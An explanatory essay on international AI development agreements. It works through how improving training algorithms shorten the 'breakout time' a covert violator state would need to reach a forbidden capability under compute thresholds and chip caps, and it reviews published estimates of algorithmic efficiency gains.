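# How more efficient algorithms shorten the breakout time of an AI agreement

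## What an AI agreement caps and what breakout time measures

Several research groups have drafted international agreements under which states would halt or slow the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of the groups fear that people could use such systems to make biological weapons, and others fear that the systems could escape human control. Under any of these agreements, a state that stops while its rivals continue loses ground, so each state will want evidence that the others have stopped too.

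An AI agreement can cap the computing used to train a system, because a developer can estimate the amount beforehand and inspectors can check the estimate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would have preferred to limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can tell before training what a new system will be able to do. The computing also depends on hardware from a narrow supply chain. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

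MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation in Berkeley whose staff think that building superhuman AI with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Its Technical Governance Team wrote the draft, which has fifteen articles and would bind the United States and China first. The draft forbids "artificial superintelligence", which it defines as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for such a treaty did not exist, but they still put a number on every limit. Other groups continue to use the draft as a point of reference. For example, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) names it as one of two durable regimes that a temporary slowdown could lead to.

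### Compute and its units

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI counted about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first of which was GPT-4.

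Speed, unlike total compute, is measured in FLOP per second. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, which is any hardware that calculates as fast as one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Scher and colleagues set this unit at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 10^15. Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the seconds they run. One H100 at full use would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s, if they could share the work without loss, would need a little over a day.

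Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, which a developer might use to understate its operation count. The draft prevents this by counting the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### Training a model and running it

A model consists of adjustable numbers called weights, and current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Pre-training sets the weights for the first time by passing a very large amount of text or other data through the model and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. Post-training is any further training, for instance to make the model follow instructions or work through hard problems. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights.

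Training an AI model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and running it takes a single cluster of a few chips. Pre-training has to process the whole body of training data, while answering a question only requires processing the question and the answer. A company that serves millions of customers still needs many chips, but a group that wants one working copy does not.

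Proposals of this kind try to stop dangerous models from being built, rather than control them afterwards, because weights are files that anyone who holds them can copy. Barnett gives the size of the largest openly released models as about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a cluster worth about half a million dollars in 2025 could just about hold such a model. If a model of that size were dangerous, inspectors would have to watch clusters of that size everywhere, and a state that claimed to have deleted its copies could not prove it. Barnett adds that the line between training and use may blur, since "reasoning" models gain ability from more computing at the time of use.

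### The two limits

An agreement can set a training threshold, which limits the total FLOP that may go into training one model. It can also set a chip cap, which limits how many AI chips a party may hold outside monitoring.

A training threshold stops a company or government laboratory from using a declared data centre, whose chips inspectors know about, to train a stronger model than the parties have agreed to tolerate. It has no effect on a hidden data centre, because nobody is counting the computation done there. The chip cap covers that case by keeping unmonitored hardware so slow that a forbidden run would take years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification along the same line. Inspectors must first find the chips, then check that those chips are not carrying out a large training run.

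The MIRI draft has both limits. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, hand over the training code for review, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and use only approved techniques. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to consent in writing, on site, before the run starts. Training below 10^22 FLOP would not require permission.

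The draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which it defines to include any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. The definition is this broad because developers have already released the weights of many strong models. A treaty cannot recall those weights, but it can prevent large improvements to the models.

The chip cap is 16 H100-equivalents. Any larger cluster counts as a "covered chip cluster", and states would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities open to inspection. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a task together. A second criterion, total memory, covers clusters that are slow but large.

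Scher and colleagues chose a chip cap of 16 to be consistent with the training thresholds. They calculated that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The other times below are scaled in proportion from these figures, on the generous assumption that a large cluster wastes no more of its capacity than a small one.

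| Limit in the MIRI draft | Rule above the limit | Time to reach it with 16 H100-equivalents | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training at all | 2 years | 28 hours |

The last column matters because the cap applies to each cluster, and a state that means to cheat will not respect it. How many chips such a state could hide is uncertain. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, also gives a figure of 10,000 for sites whose owners don't try to hide them. If the owners do try, the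 survey cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of, say, 5,000 chips each might also carry out one large run together as methods for training across distant sites improve.

So the largest hidden stock that intelligence services might miss would cross the draft's highest threshold in about a day. Scher and colleagues set that threshold below the level at which they expect danger, which makes this less alarming than it sounds. The time that matters is how long it would take to reach the forbidden capability.

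### Breakout time and the warning it has to allow

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to reach the forbidden capability with the chips it has, counted from when it starts trying. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it meant the time a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more.

The dash can be open or covert. A government may expel the inspectors and use its declared data centres for training. It then has a very large number of chips, so the breakout time is short, but everyone can see it start. Alternatively, it may run a covert project with only the chips it has managed to hide, which takes longer but may go undetected for months.

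Scher and colleagues consider the objection that breakout time is too short under any treaty that lets AI chips remain. They write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties scrapped both the chips and the factories. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI systems, and it relies on inspection and willingness to enforce the treaty.

Whether a given breakout time is long enough depends on the warning time needed, which is the time the other parties take to detect a breakout and act on it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, states the condition formally. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it, both of which have agreed to pause. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader stays ahead only if

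detection delay + response delay < the follower's catch-up time.

If the pause is due to end before the leader could respond, the time left in the pause replaces the left-hand side of the inequality. Catch-up time here is how long the follower needs to draw level with the frozen leader, a nearer goal than superintelligence, but the inequality has the same form for any forbidden capability. In Gan's example, the catch-up time is 12 months when the pause begins and 8.6 months a year later, because both countries have kept adding chips. An inspection system that takes ten months to notice a violation would be good enough at the start but too slow a year later. Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates of any real country's position.

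Applying the condition requires a figure for its right-hand side, and here the nuclear analogy is weaker. Physicists know how much enriched uranium a bomb takes, but nobody knows how much compute superintelligence takes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is their main reason for setting the thresholds low. If some model has already reached a capability, developers or outside analysts can at least estimate the compute required from what that model's training used.

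In September 2026, ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, a proposal appeared online that would base a pause on breakout time. Its author argues that the usual limits (a freeze at today's frontier, a cap on chips, a cap on training runs) don't take into account how long a violator would need to get from there to a dangerous level of capability. Under the proposal, the parties would instead cap capability at a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous one. The proposal defines an AI as dangerous if it can carry out AI research and improve its own successors without human help, or if it can help someone attack people with biological weapons.

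Each new AI model helps researchers build the next one, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium does not speed up the enrichment of the next. The argument is that the last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous model therefore takes less time than the fifth before it, and that researchers who have a harmless model may need little time to build a dangerous one.

The author targets a breakout time of two to three years out of caution about the estimate. The author wants to be confident that the real figure is at least one year, a minimum the author calls somewhat arbitrary, and would rather aim at three years and get one than aim at one year and get four months. For the same breakout time, an agreement could allow stronger models if it allowed fewer chips. A pause that allows OpenAI's GPT-6 and some number of chips might be equivalent to one that allows a weaker model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0,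 and twice as many chips. The author also believes that AI capable of improving itself is only one to two years away at the current pace. A target of two to three years would then mean going back to weaker models or holding far fewer chips, and the author leans towards destroying the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's strongest models.

The proposal does not calculate how many months a breakout would take from a given starting model with a given number of chips, so nobody has worked out the conditions under which its target of two to three years would hold. That calculation would need an estimate of the required compute, meaning the training compute needed to reach a given capability with the algorithms and data available at a given date. The date matters because the required compute changes with the algorithms and data. If they stayed the same, the breakout time would depend on the number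 of chips and how heavily the violator used them, and inspectors could hope to put bounds on both.

Training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold, which is why their plans would also restrict research into better training methods. Other proposals face the same uncertainty. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose ending the production of chips that can train models. They estimate that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending among other things on how fast training becomes more efficient. A party that signs an agreement with a breakout time of three years therefore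 needs to know how long the breakout time will stay at three years if nobody adds a chip.

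## How a falling compute requirement shortens breakout time

Breakout time equals the required compute divided by the combined speed of the violator's chips. If the required compute halves, so does the breakout time, even if the violator gains no chips. A breakout time of three years therefore starts to shrink as soon as the agreement is signed if training methods keep improving.

### The formula

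Let C0 be the compute that the forbidden capability requires on the day the parties sign. Suppose that better algorithms and data cut this amount by half every h months, where h is the halving time. After t months the required compute is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h).

After one halving time the exponent is −1 and half of C0 remains. After two halving times a quarter remains.

Researchers usually report the fall as a yearly factor. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, it halves log2(r) times in twelve months, so

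h = 12 / log2(r) months.

If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, it halves 1.58 times a year, or once every 7.6 months. A tenfold yearly fall gives a halving time of 3.6 months, and a sixtyfold fall gives 2.0 months. The threefold figure comes from Scher and colleagues and the sixtyfold figure from Barnett. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives tenfold as its best guess in its newsletter. The halving time at sixtyfold is about a quarter of that at threefold, although the yearly fall is twenty times as large.

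The violator's speed P, in FLOP per second, is the number of hidden chips, times the top speed of one chip, times the share of that speed which the training run really achieves. Breakout time is then

T(t) = C(t) / P = T0 × 2^(−t/h), where T0 = C0 / P.

P affects the breakout time only through T0. So the number of hidden chips determines the breakout time at signing, and the halving time determines how fast it shrinks afterwards.

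This fall is equivalent to growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. If the requirement falls tenfold in a year, 100,000 hidden chips can do as much at the end of the year as a million could at the start.

The formula assumes that the violator starts with the best methods available that day and keeps them until the run ends. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) similarly treats the training recipe as more or less fixed from the start, though it assumes a developer can add newer chips halfway through a run.

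### A worked example

The figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The forbidden capability requires 5×10^27 FLOP at signing, about 1,700 times what DeepSeek-V3 took. The violator has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents and gets half of their top speed. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, that makes

P = 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 5×10^19 FLOP per second.

Dividing 5×10^27 by 5×10^19 gives 10^8 seconds, which is 1,157 days or about 38 months. If algorithms did not improve, the other parties would have more than three years to notice the run and stop it, but a falling compute requirement shortens that time.

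| Fall in required compute | Halving time | Breakout time at signing | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 7.6 months | 38 months | 22 months | 386 days | 129 days |
| 10× a year | 3.6 months | 38 months | 12 months | 116 days | 12 days |
| 60× a year | 2.0 months | 38 months | 4.9 months | 19 days | 7.7 hours |

The survey *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out a hidden stock of up to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought even more into China through 2025, between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Nobody has shown that these chips form a single hidden stock, but if one project did control 660,000 of them, the 38 months would shrink to less than six.

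The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a higher estimate for *AI 2040: Plan A*, its scenario of a deal between the United States and China. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which gives a breakout time of 77 days in this example. According to a reply in the same thread, the median does not account for detection, so it is closer to the amount a state could divert than the amount it could keep.

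A chip also runs faster on lower-precision numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on 16-bit numbers. If the violator could train on 8-bit numbers without using more operations, it would need 19 months instead of 38.

Chips that were new when the agreement was signed could probably last through a 38-month run. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from a Washington think tank, notes that developers have used earlier generations for frontier training for roughly four years. A project that could not openly buy replacements would still lose some speed as chips failed.

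### The date on which the warning runs out

Let D be the warning time needed. The agreement stops being safe when T(t) has fallen to D, so the date follows from

T0 × 2^(−t/h) = D.

Rearranging gives 2^(t/h) = T0/D, and taking logarithms gives

t = h × log2(T0/D).

*AI breakout time*, the September 2026 proposal to base a pause on breakout time, sets a one-year minimum to allow for how slowly human institutions react, since many organisations hold their top-level meetings only once a year. With D at 12 months, the ratio T0/D in the example is 3.17, so the breakout time drops below a year once the compute requirement has halved 1.66 times. That takes 12.6 months from signing if the requirement falls threefold a year, 6.0 months if it falls tenfold and 3.4 months if it falls sixtyfold.

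If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, an agreement whose breakout time really starts at three years, the proposal's upper target, will have a breakout time of one year after twelve months. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, this takes 5.7 months. The proposal's margin for a wrong estimate is therefore also its whole allowance for better algorithms, and the parties cannot use it for both. The proposal would ban research into efficiency and lower the permitted level of capability if a new method leaked, which implies that the target does not hold by itself.

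An agreement starts with a margin of T0/D, and because the formula takes the logarithm of this margin, doubling it adds one halving time to the life of the agreement. If intelligence services find half of the hidden chips, leaving 50,000, the breakout time at signing doubles to 76 months. The crossing date then comes 7.6 months later if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, 3.6 months later if it falls tenfold, and 2.0 months later if it falls sixtyfold. Cutting the warning time needed from twelve months to six delays the crossing date by the same amount. To gain four more years at a threefold yearly fall, the parties would have to reduce the hidden stock 81-fold, from 100,000 chips to about 1,200. At a tenfold yearly fall, they would have to reduce it to ten chips.

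The crossing date also depends on the logarithm of C0, and the estimate of C0 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the crossing comes 25 months later with the requirement falling threefold a year, and one year later with it falling tenfold a year. If the true requirement is ten times lower, the example starts with a breakout time of under four months, so a year's warning was never available.

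Gan's model of a pause also has a crossing date, but the cause is a stock of chips that doubles every six months. The follower's catch-up time starts at 12 months and drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Below that point, each country would lose more from monitoring strong enough to deter cheating than it gains from cooperating. The decline is this slow because Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, so catch-up time takes almost two years to halve. Even at the threefold rate, the decline in the worked example is about three times as fast.

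When the compute requirement falls slowly, a small loss of warning moves the last safe date much earlier. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in restarting work moves it from month 18.9 to month 14.8. In the example with 100,000 chips and a threefold fall, by contrast, needing thirteen months of warning instead of twelve moves it less than one month earlier.

A violator could add hidden chips while the compute requirement falls. If its chips doubled and the requirement fell threefold every year, the breakout time would fall sixfold a year, halving every 4.6 months.

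### The best moment to start

The breakout time at signing is how long a violator needs if it starts immediately, but a violator can finish sooner by waiting for the compute requirement to fall. In the example, a violator that starts on the first day finishes after 38 months. One that waits a year, while the requirement falls to a third, then needs only 12.7 months and finishes 24.7 months after signing, more than a year earlier.

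The finishing date of a run that starts at time t is t + T(t). Another month of waiting costs one month and saves however much the breakout time shrinks in that month. The breakout time shrinks at a rate of (ln 2 / h) × T(t) per month, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Waiting therefore pays as long as T(t) is greater than h / ln 2, and the best moment to start comes when the two are equal. Written with the yearly factor, h / ln 2 is 12 / ln r months. Putting the best moment into the expression for the finishing date gives

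earliest finish = (h / ln 2) × [1 + ln(T0 × ln 2 / h)].

| Fall in required compute | Breakout time drops below 12 months | Drops below 6 months | Best moment to start | Length of the run then | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | month 12.6 | month 20.2 | month 13.6 | 10.9 months | month 24.5 |
| 10× a year | month 6.0 | month 9.6 | month 10.4 | 5.2 months | month 15.6 |
| 60× a year | month 3.4 | month 5.4 | month 7.5 | 2.9 months | month 10.4 |

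*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, works out whether an astronomer with a fixed budget should buy a computer now or wait. It assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take less than 18 / ln 2 months, about 26, on today's machines should then start immediately, and a longer one should wait until new machines could finish it in 26 months. A 41.2-month job, for example, finishes 3.25 months sooner if it starts after a year's wait. The same calculation gives a violator with a 38-month training job a larger gain from waiting, 13.5 months, because training efficiency that triples each year doubles every 7.6 months instead of every 18.

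*Simulations* (2012) also makes the waiting argument, but cautions that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will at some point fail. The same caution applies to the fall in required compute.

Sevilla and colleagues used the same reasoning to ask how long an ordinary company should train a model. They found that a run longer than 1/g years falls behind one that starts later, where g is the combined yearly growth rate of hardware and software. Epoch AI later updated the growth estimates to threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware, which gives a longest sensible run of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. A covert project that cannot buy newer chips gains only from better algorithms, so its longest sensible run is the 10.9 months in the table.

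The best-timed run lasts 12 / ln r months, regardless of the number of hidden chips or C0. A tighter chip cap therefore delays a patient violator's start but doesn't shorten or lengthen its run. Halving the hidden stock delays the earliest finish by one halving time of the compute requirement, and inspectors still have 10.9 months to catch the run at the threefold rate, or 2.9 months at the sixtyfold rate. If the other parties need a year to stop a run, a best-timed run finishes before they can stop it at all three rates.

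Suppose instead that they need only six months of warning, and that the requirement falls threefold a year. A run of 10.9 months would then fail, so the violator has to wait until month 20.2, when the run takes six months, and finishes in month 26.2. Halving the warning time needed from a year to six months therefore delays the finish by less than two months. If the requirement falls tenfold or sixtyfold a year, the change makes no difference, because the best-timed run already takes less than six months.

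A violator that fears discovery during the run would wait longer than the table suggests. At the threefold rate, starting in month 24 instead of month 13.6 shortens the run from 10.9 months to 4.2 and delays the finish by less than four months. But waiting also gives intelligence services more time to find the chips, a risk the formula does not include.

Waiting also helps the violator only if methods keep improving after signing and the violator can obtain them. If the breakout time is 38 months at signing, the compute requirement must fall by more than a factor of about 1.37 a year for waiting to help. Below that rate, the violator does best to start immediately, and the other parties have the full 38 months.

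The assumption that a run keeps its original methods, by contrast, lengthens the estimated breakout time. If a violator could switch to each new method mid-run and get the full benefit on the remaining training, it would have no reason to wait. It would start on the first day and finish after 16.4, 11.0 or 7.7 months at the three rates. Real projects probably fall between the two cases, since a developer can continue training an existing model on better data but cannot easily change the model's structure.

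### What efficiency does not remove

Taken literally, the formula gives absurd results. If the compute requirement falls sixtyfold a year, the violator's breakout time is 7.7 hours after two years. After five years, a single H100 at half speed would reach the forbidden capability in under four hours. Something has to stop the fall before then. The possible limits either slow the violator by a constant factor or set a minimum time.

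Failed runs and experiments mostly belong to the constant factor. Large runs often break down. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of OPT, a Meta language model, whose engineers could train for at most one or two days on a cluster of 128 machines before a failure needed attention. Bugs can also force a team to discard a half-finished run. The assumption that the chips reach only half their top speed already covers some of these losses.

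Developers also use much of their compute on trial runs that test methods at a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies could keep increasing the size of their largest runs fivefold a year for one or two more years by shifting compute to training from other uses, which is possible only because final training now takes a limited part of the total. If experiments and failures use as much of a covert project's compute as the final run, its breakout time doubles, which by the logarithm above is worth one halving time. It may be worth less, because a violator that waits for the best moment leaves its chips idle for 13.6 months at the threefold rate and can run its experiments then, though it would be active and detectable for longer.

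The compute needed to reach a given capability falls partly because developers train on better data, and Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that better data may account for most of the fall. A violator can copy a published method in days, but it has to buy or build a dataset, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on theirs. Without comparable data, a covert project's compute requirement would fall more slowly than the commonly cited rate. However, collecting data needs few AI chips, so a patient violator can do much of it before its training run begins.

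Memory limits how few chips a violator can use, and better algorithms cut the number of operations faster than they cut the size of the model. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT took 3 percent of the larger model's compute to train and kept 97 percent of its ability, but it still had 60 percent as many weights. One small model is weak evidence about frontier systems, but it shows that compute and model size can fall at very different rates.

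Memory is no obstacle for 100,000 chips, which together hold about eight million gigabytes, thousands of times the size of the largest openly released models. Memory does matter for the clusters that an agreement leaves unmonitored. By the formula, 16 H100s at half speed could reach 5×10^27 FLOP's worth of capability within a year once the requirement had fallen about 20,000-fold. That would take 9.0 years if the requirement fell threefold a year, 4.3 years at tenfold and 2.4 years at sixtyfold. Barnett warns that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if efficiency gains went that far, for instance if one consumer graphics card were enough.

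Sixteen H100s have barely enough memory to run a large model, and training takes more because it stores several extra numbers for each weight. A violator could instead link many small clusters over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* calculates that limiting memory as well as speed nearly doubles the cost of such a network and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. Efficiency gains alone do not overcome the memory limit, but smaller models of the same ability would.

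Only the training run itself sets a real minimum time. Training proceeds in steps, and each step adjusts the weights produced by the one before. More chips can shorten a step or put more data through it, but beyond some point they no longer help, and a certain number of steps has to happen one after another. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* lists training time as one of two obstacles to very fast progress on fixed hardware, since each new generation could take months to train. The other is the limited number of experiments that can run at the same time. Forethought thinks developers could plausibly work around both, partly because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. It also argues that AI systems able to do the research themselves might speed up progress, in which case the halving time would shrink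 during the agreement.

The lengths of past training runs are a poor guide to how short a run could be. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, while algorithms were improving quickly. Companies used the gains to build stronger models and trained them for longer. A violator that only wants to reach a fixed capability would use the same gains to finish sooner. Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of the longest sensible run doesn't show how short a run could be either.

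Both kinds of limit fit into the formula. Let k be the factor by which failures and experiments multiply the compute, and let F be the time that no efficiency gain removes. Then

T(t) = F + k × T0 × 2^(−t/h),

and the breakout time drops below the warning time needed at

t = h × log2(k × T0 / (D − F)).

Suppose k = 2, which doubles the compute needed, and F = 3 months. The breakout time at signing rises from 38 months to 79. It falls below a year after 23.3, 11.1 or 6.3 months at the three rates, roughly twice as late as before. If the three fixed months come after the violator has settled on its methods, it can finish no earlier than 35.1, 22.2 or 15.5 months after signing. The doubled compute delays the finish by one halving time, and the fixed period adds three months.

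When D is smaller than F, there is no crossing date, because the breakout time never falls to the warning time needed. Parties that could detect a run and act within two months would be safe in the assumed case however fast algorithms improved, as long as no one found a way to train in less than three months. For parties that need six months or a year, the floor only delays the crossing date, so the length of the shortest possible training run matters much less to them.

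## How fast the compute requirement has been falling

The worked example used compute requirements that fall threefold, tenfold and sixtyfold a year. At these rates, a year's warning ends between three and thirteen months after signing. The rates differ so much because researchers studied different models from different years and measured the fall in different ways.

Every method needs three facts about each AI model: when it came out, how well it performs, and how much compute its training took. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score, measure performance. Release dates are public, but developers of leading models seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Some developers also use far more compute than they need, so even an exact figure would not show how much a model required. Researchers therefore either look only at the models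 that used the least compute for their performance or use statistics to correct for the excess.

### Reaching an old score with less compute

The most direct way to measure the fall is to pick a score that a model has already reached and track the least compute that later models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They retrained 15 popular open-source models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The lowest count fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which is a halving every 16 months, or a 1.7-fold fall per year.

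Training usually passes over the same images many times, and the newer models needed fewer passes as well as fewer operations per pass. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one, and the halving time would have been 17 or 18 months. An error of this size has little effect on the halving time because it is spread over seven years.

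Over short periods the same method gives much faster rates. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the same research, gives several examples. In translation, a new design called the Transformer surpassed an older one three years later with 61 times less compute, a halving time of six months. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, needed eight times less compute than its predecessor from a year earlier. A retrained version of OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 surpassed the original after three months with a fifth of the compute. At that rate the requirement would fall 625-fold in a year. The rate probably would not last, because a team that repeats a project it has just finished avoids much of the compute it first used to work out how to do it.

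The rate also depends on the chosen score. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how long the compute requirement took to halve at five levels of accuracy on ImageNet. The yearly falls below are converted from their halving times.

| Share of images classified correctly | Halving time | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
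| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

They suggest that compute alone soon brings early models up to an easy score, so algorithms get little of the credit. But no realistic amount of compute would have brought an early model up to a score that only the best recent models reach, so there algorithms get nearly all the credit. The last row is also based on little data, because few models had reached 88 percent when they wrote.

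AlexNet classified about 63 percent of images correctly, so the 60 percent row covers nearly the same accuracy level that Hernandez and Brown studied. The halving time in that row is still only half of theirs, so the choice of accuracy level cannot explain the whole difference. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest another reason. Hernandez and Brown ran old designs on modern software libraries, which gave those designs part of the progress and made the measured gain too small.

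The method is least reliable for the abilities that the parties to an agreement care most about, which are those the newest models have only just reached or have not reached at all.

### Fitting one equation to many models

Fitting a statistical model to many classifiers at once removes the need to choose a target score. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that a classifier's accuracy depends on its effective compute and effective data, which are the actual amounts multiplied by efficiency factors that grow steadily with the calendar year. Growth in the compute factor represents algorithmic progress. They fitted this model to more than a hundred published image classifiers and estimated that the compute factor doubled every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Required compute therefore fell 2.5-fold a year, with an interval of 1.4-fold to eightfold.

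Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took the same approach to models that process text. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had results on one of three standard text collections. The score is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. In simplified form, their equation is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β,

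where N is the effective number of weights, D is the effective amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants to be estimated. N and D again grow by a fixed percentage each year even if the developer uses no more weights or text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the amount of text, so the two rates of improvement add up. If effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, required compute would halve every eight months.

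The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that did about as well as any at predicting models left out of the fit. It gives a halving time of 8.4 months for the compute requirement (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (interval 1.8 to 6.3). Pooling the ten best versions gives almost the same central figure, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues used in the MIRI draft probably goes back to this study.

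Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured only pre-training, so their rate leaves out any gains from post-training. It is also an average over a decade of uneven progress. They estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement about 7.2-fold (interval 3.3 to 46), equal to nearly two years of average progress. If a method that saved as much appeared during an agreement, a breakout time of 38 months would fall to about five months as soon as the violator learned of it. They found no strong evidence that progress sped up or slowed down, but they had too little data to detect a modest change.

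If the rate held from 2014 to 2023, the total gain would be about 22,000-fold. The researchers never observed a saving even half that large between two actual models, so they warn against long extrapolations. Designing an agreement to last a decade requires a similarly long extrapolation.

Predicting the next word is also far removed from the abilities that worry the drafters of agreements. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure ability more broadly. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which breaks any long series. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

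capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. Across three such families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute required for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

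Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it greatly change the estimated yearly fall in the compute requirement. Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives a fourfold fall per year, and Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives a twentyfold fall. With statistical error included, the range across the three model families is 1-fold (no fall) to 50-fold. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no good reason to discard it.

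They also estimated k from every model with a known training compute. This uses far more data and lowers the rate to between 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold. But newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so this estimate mixes the two effects, and they expect it to understate progress. As a check, they applied the direct method to ten narrow ranges of capability. The yearly falls ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and they called this method quite unreliable.

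### The most economical models of 2023 to 2025

Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, thought the direct method deserved more trust because it uses more models than the twelve used to estimate k. In December 2025 he applied it to recent language models, taking training compute from Epoch AI's database and performance from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he selected each model that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through those models.

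| Score on the index | Yearly fall in compute | Models on the line | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 |
| 10 | 70× | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 |
| 15 | 11× | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 |
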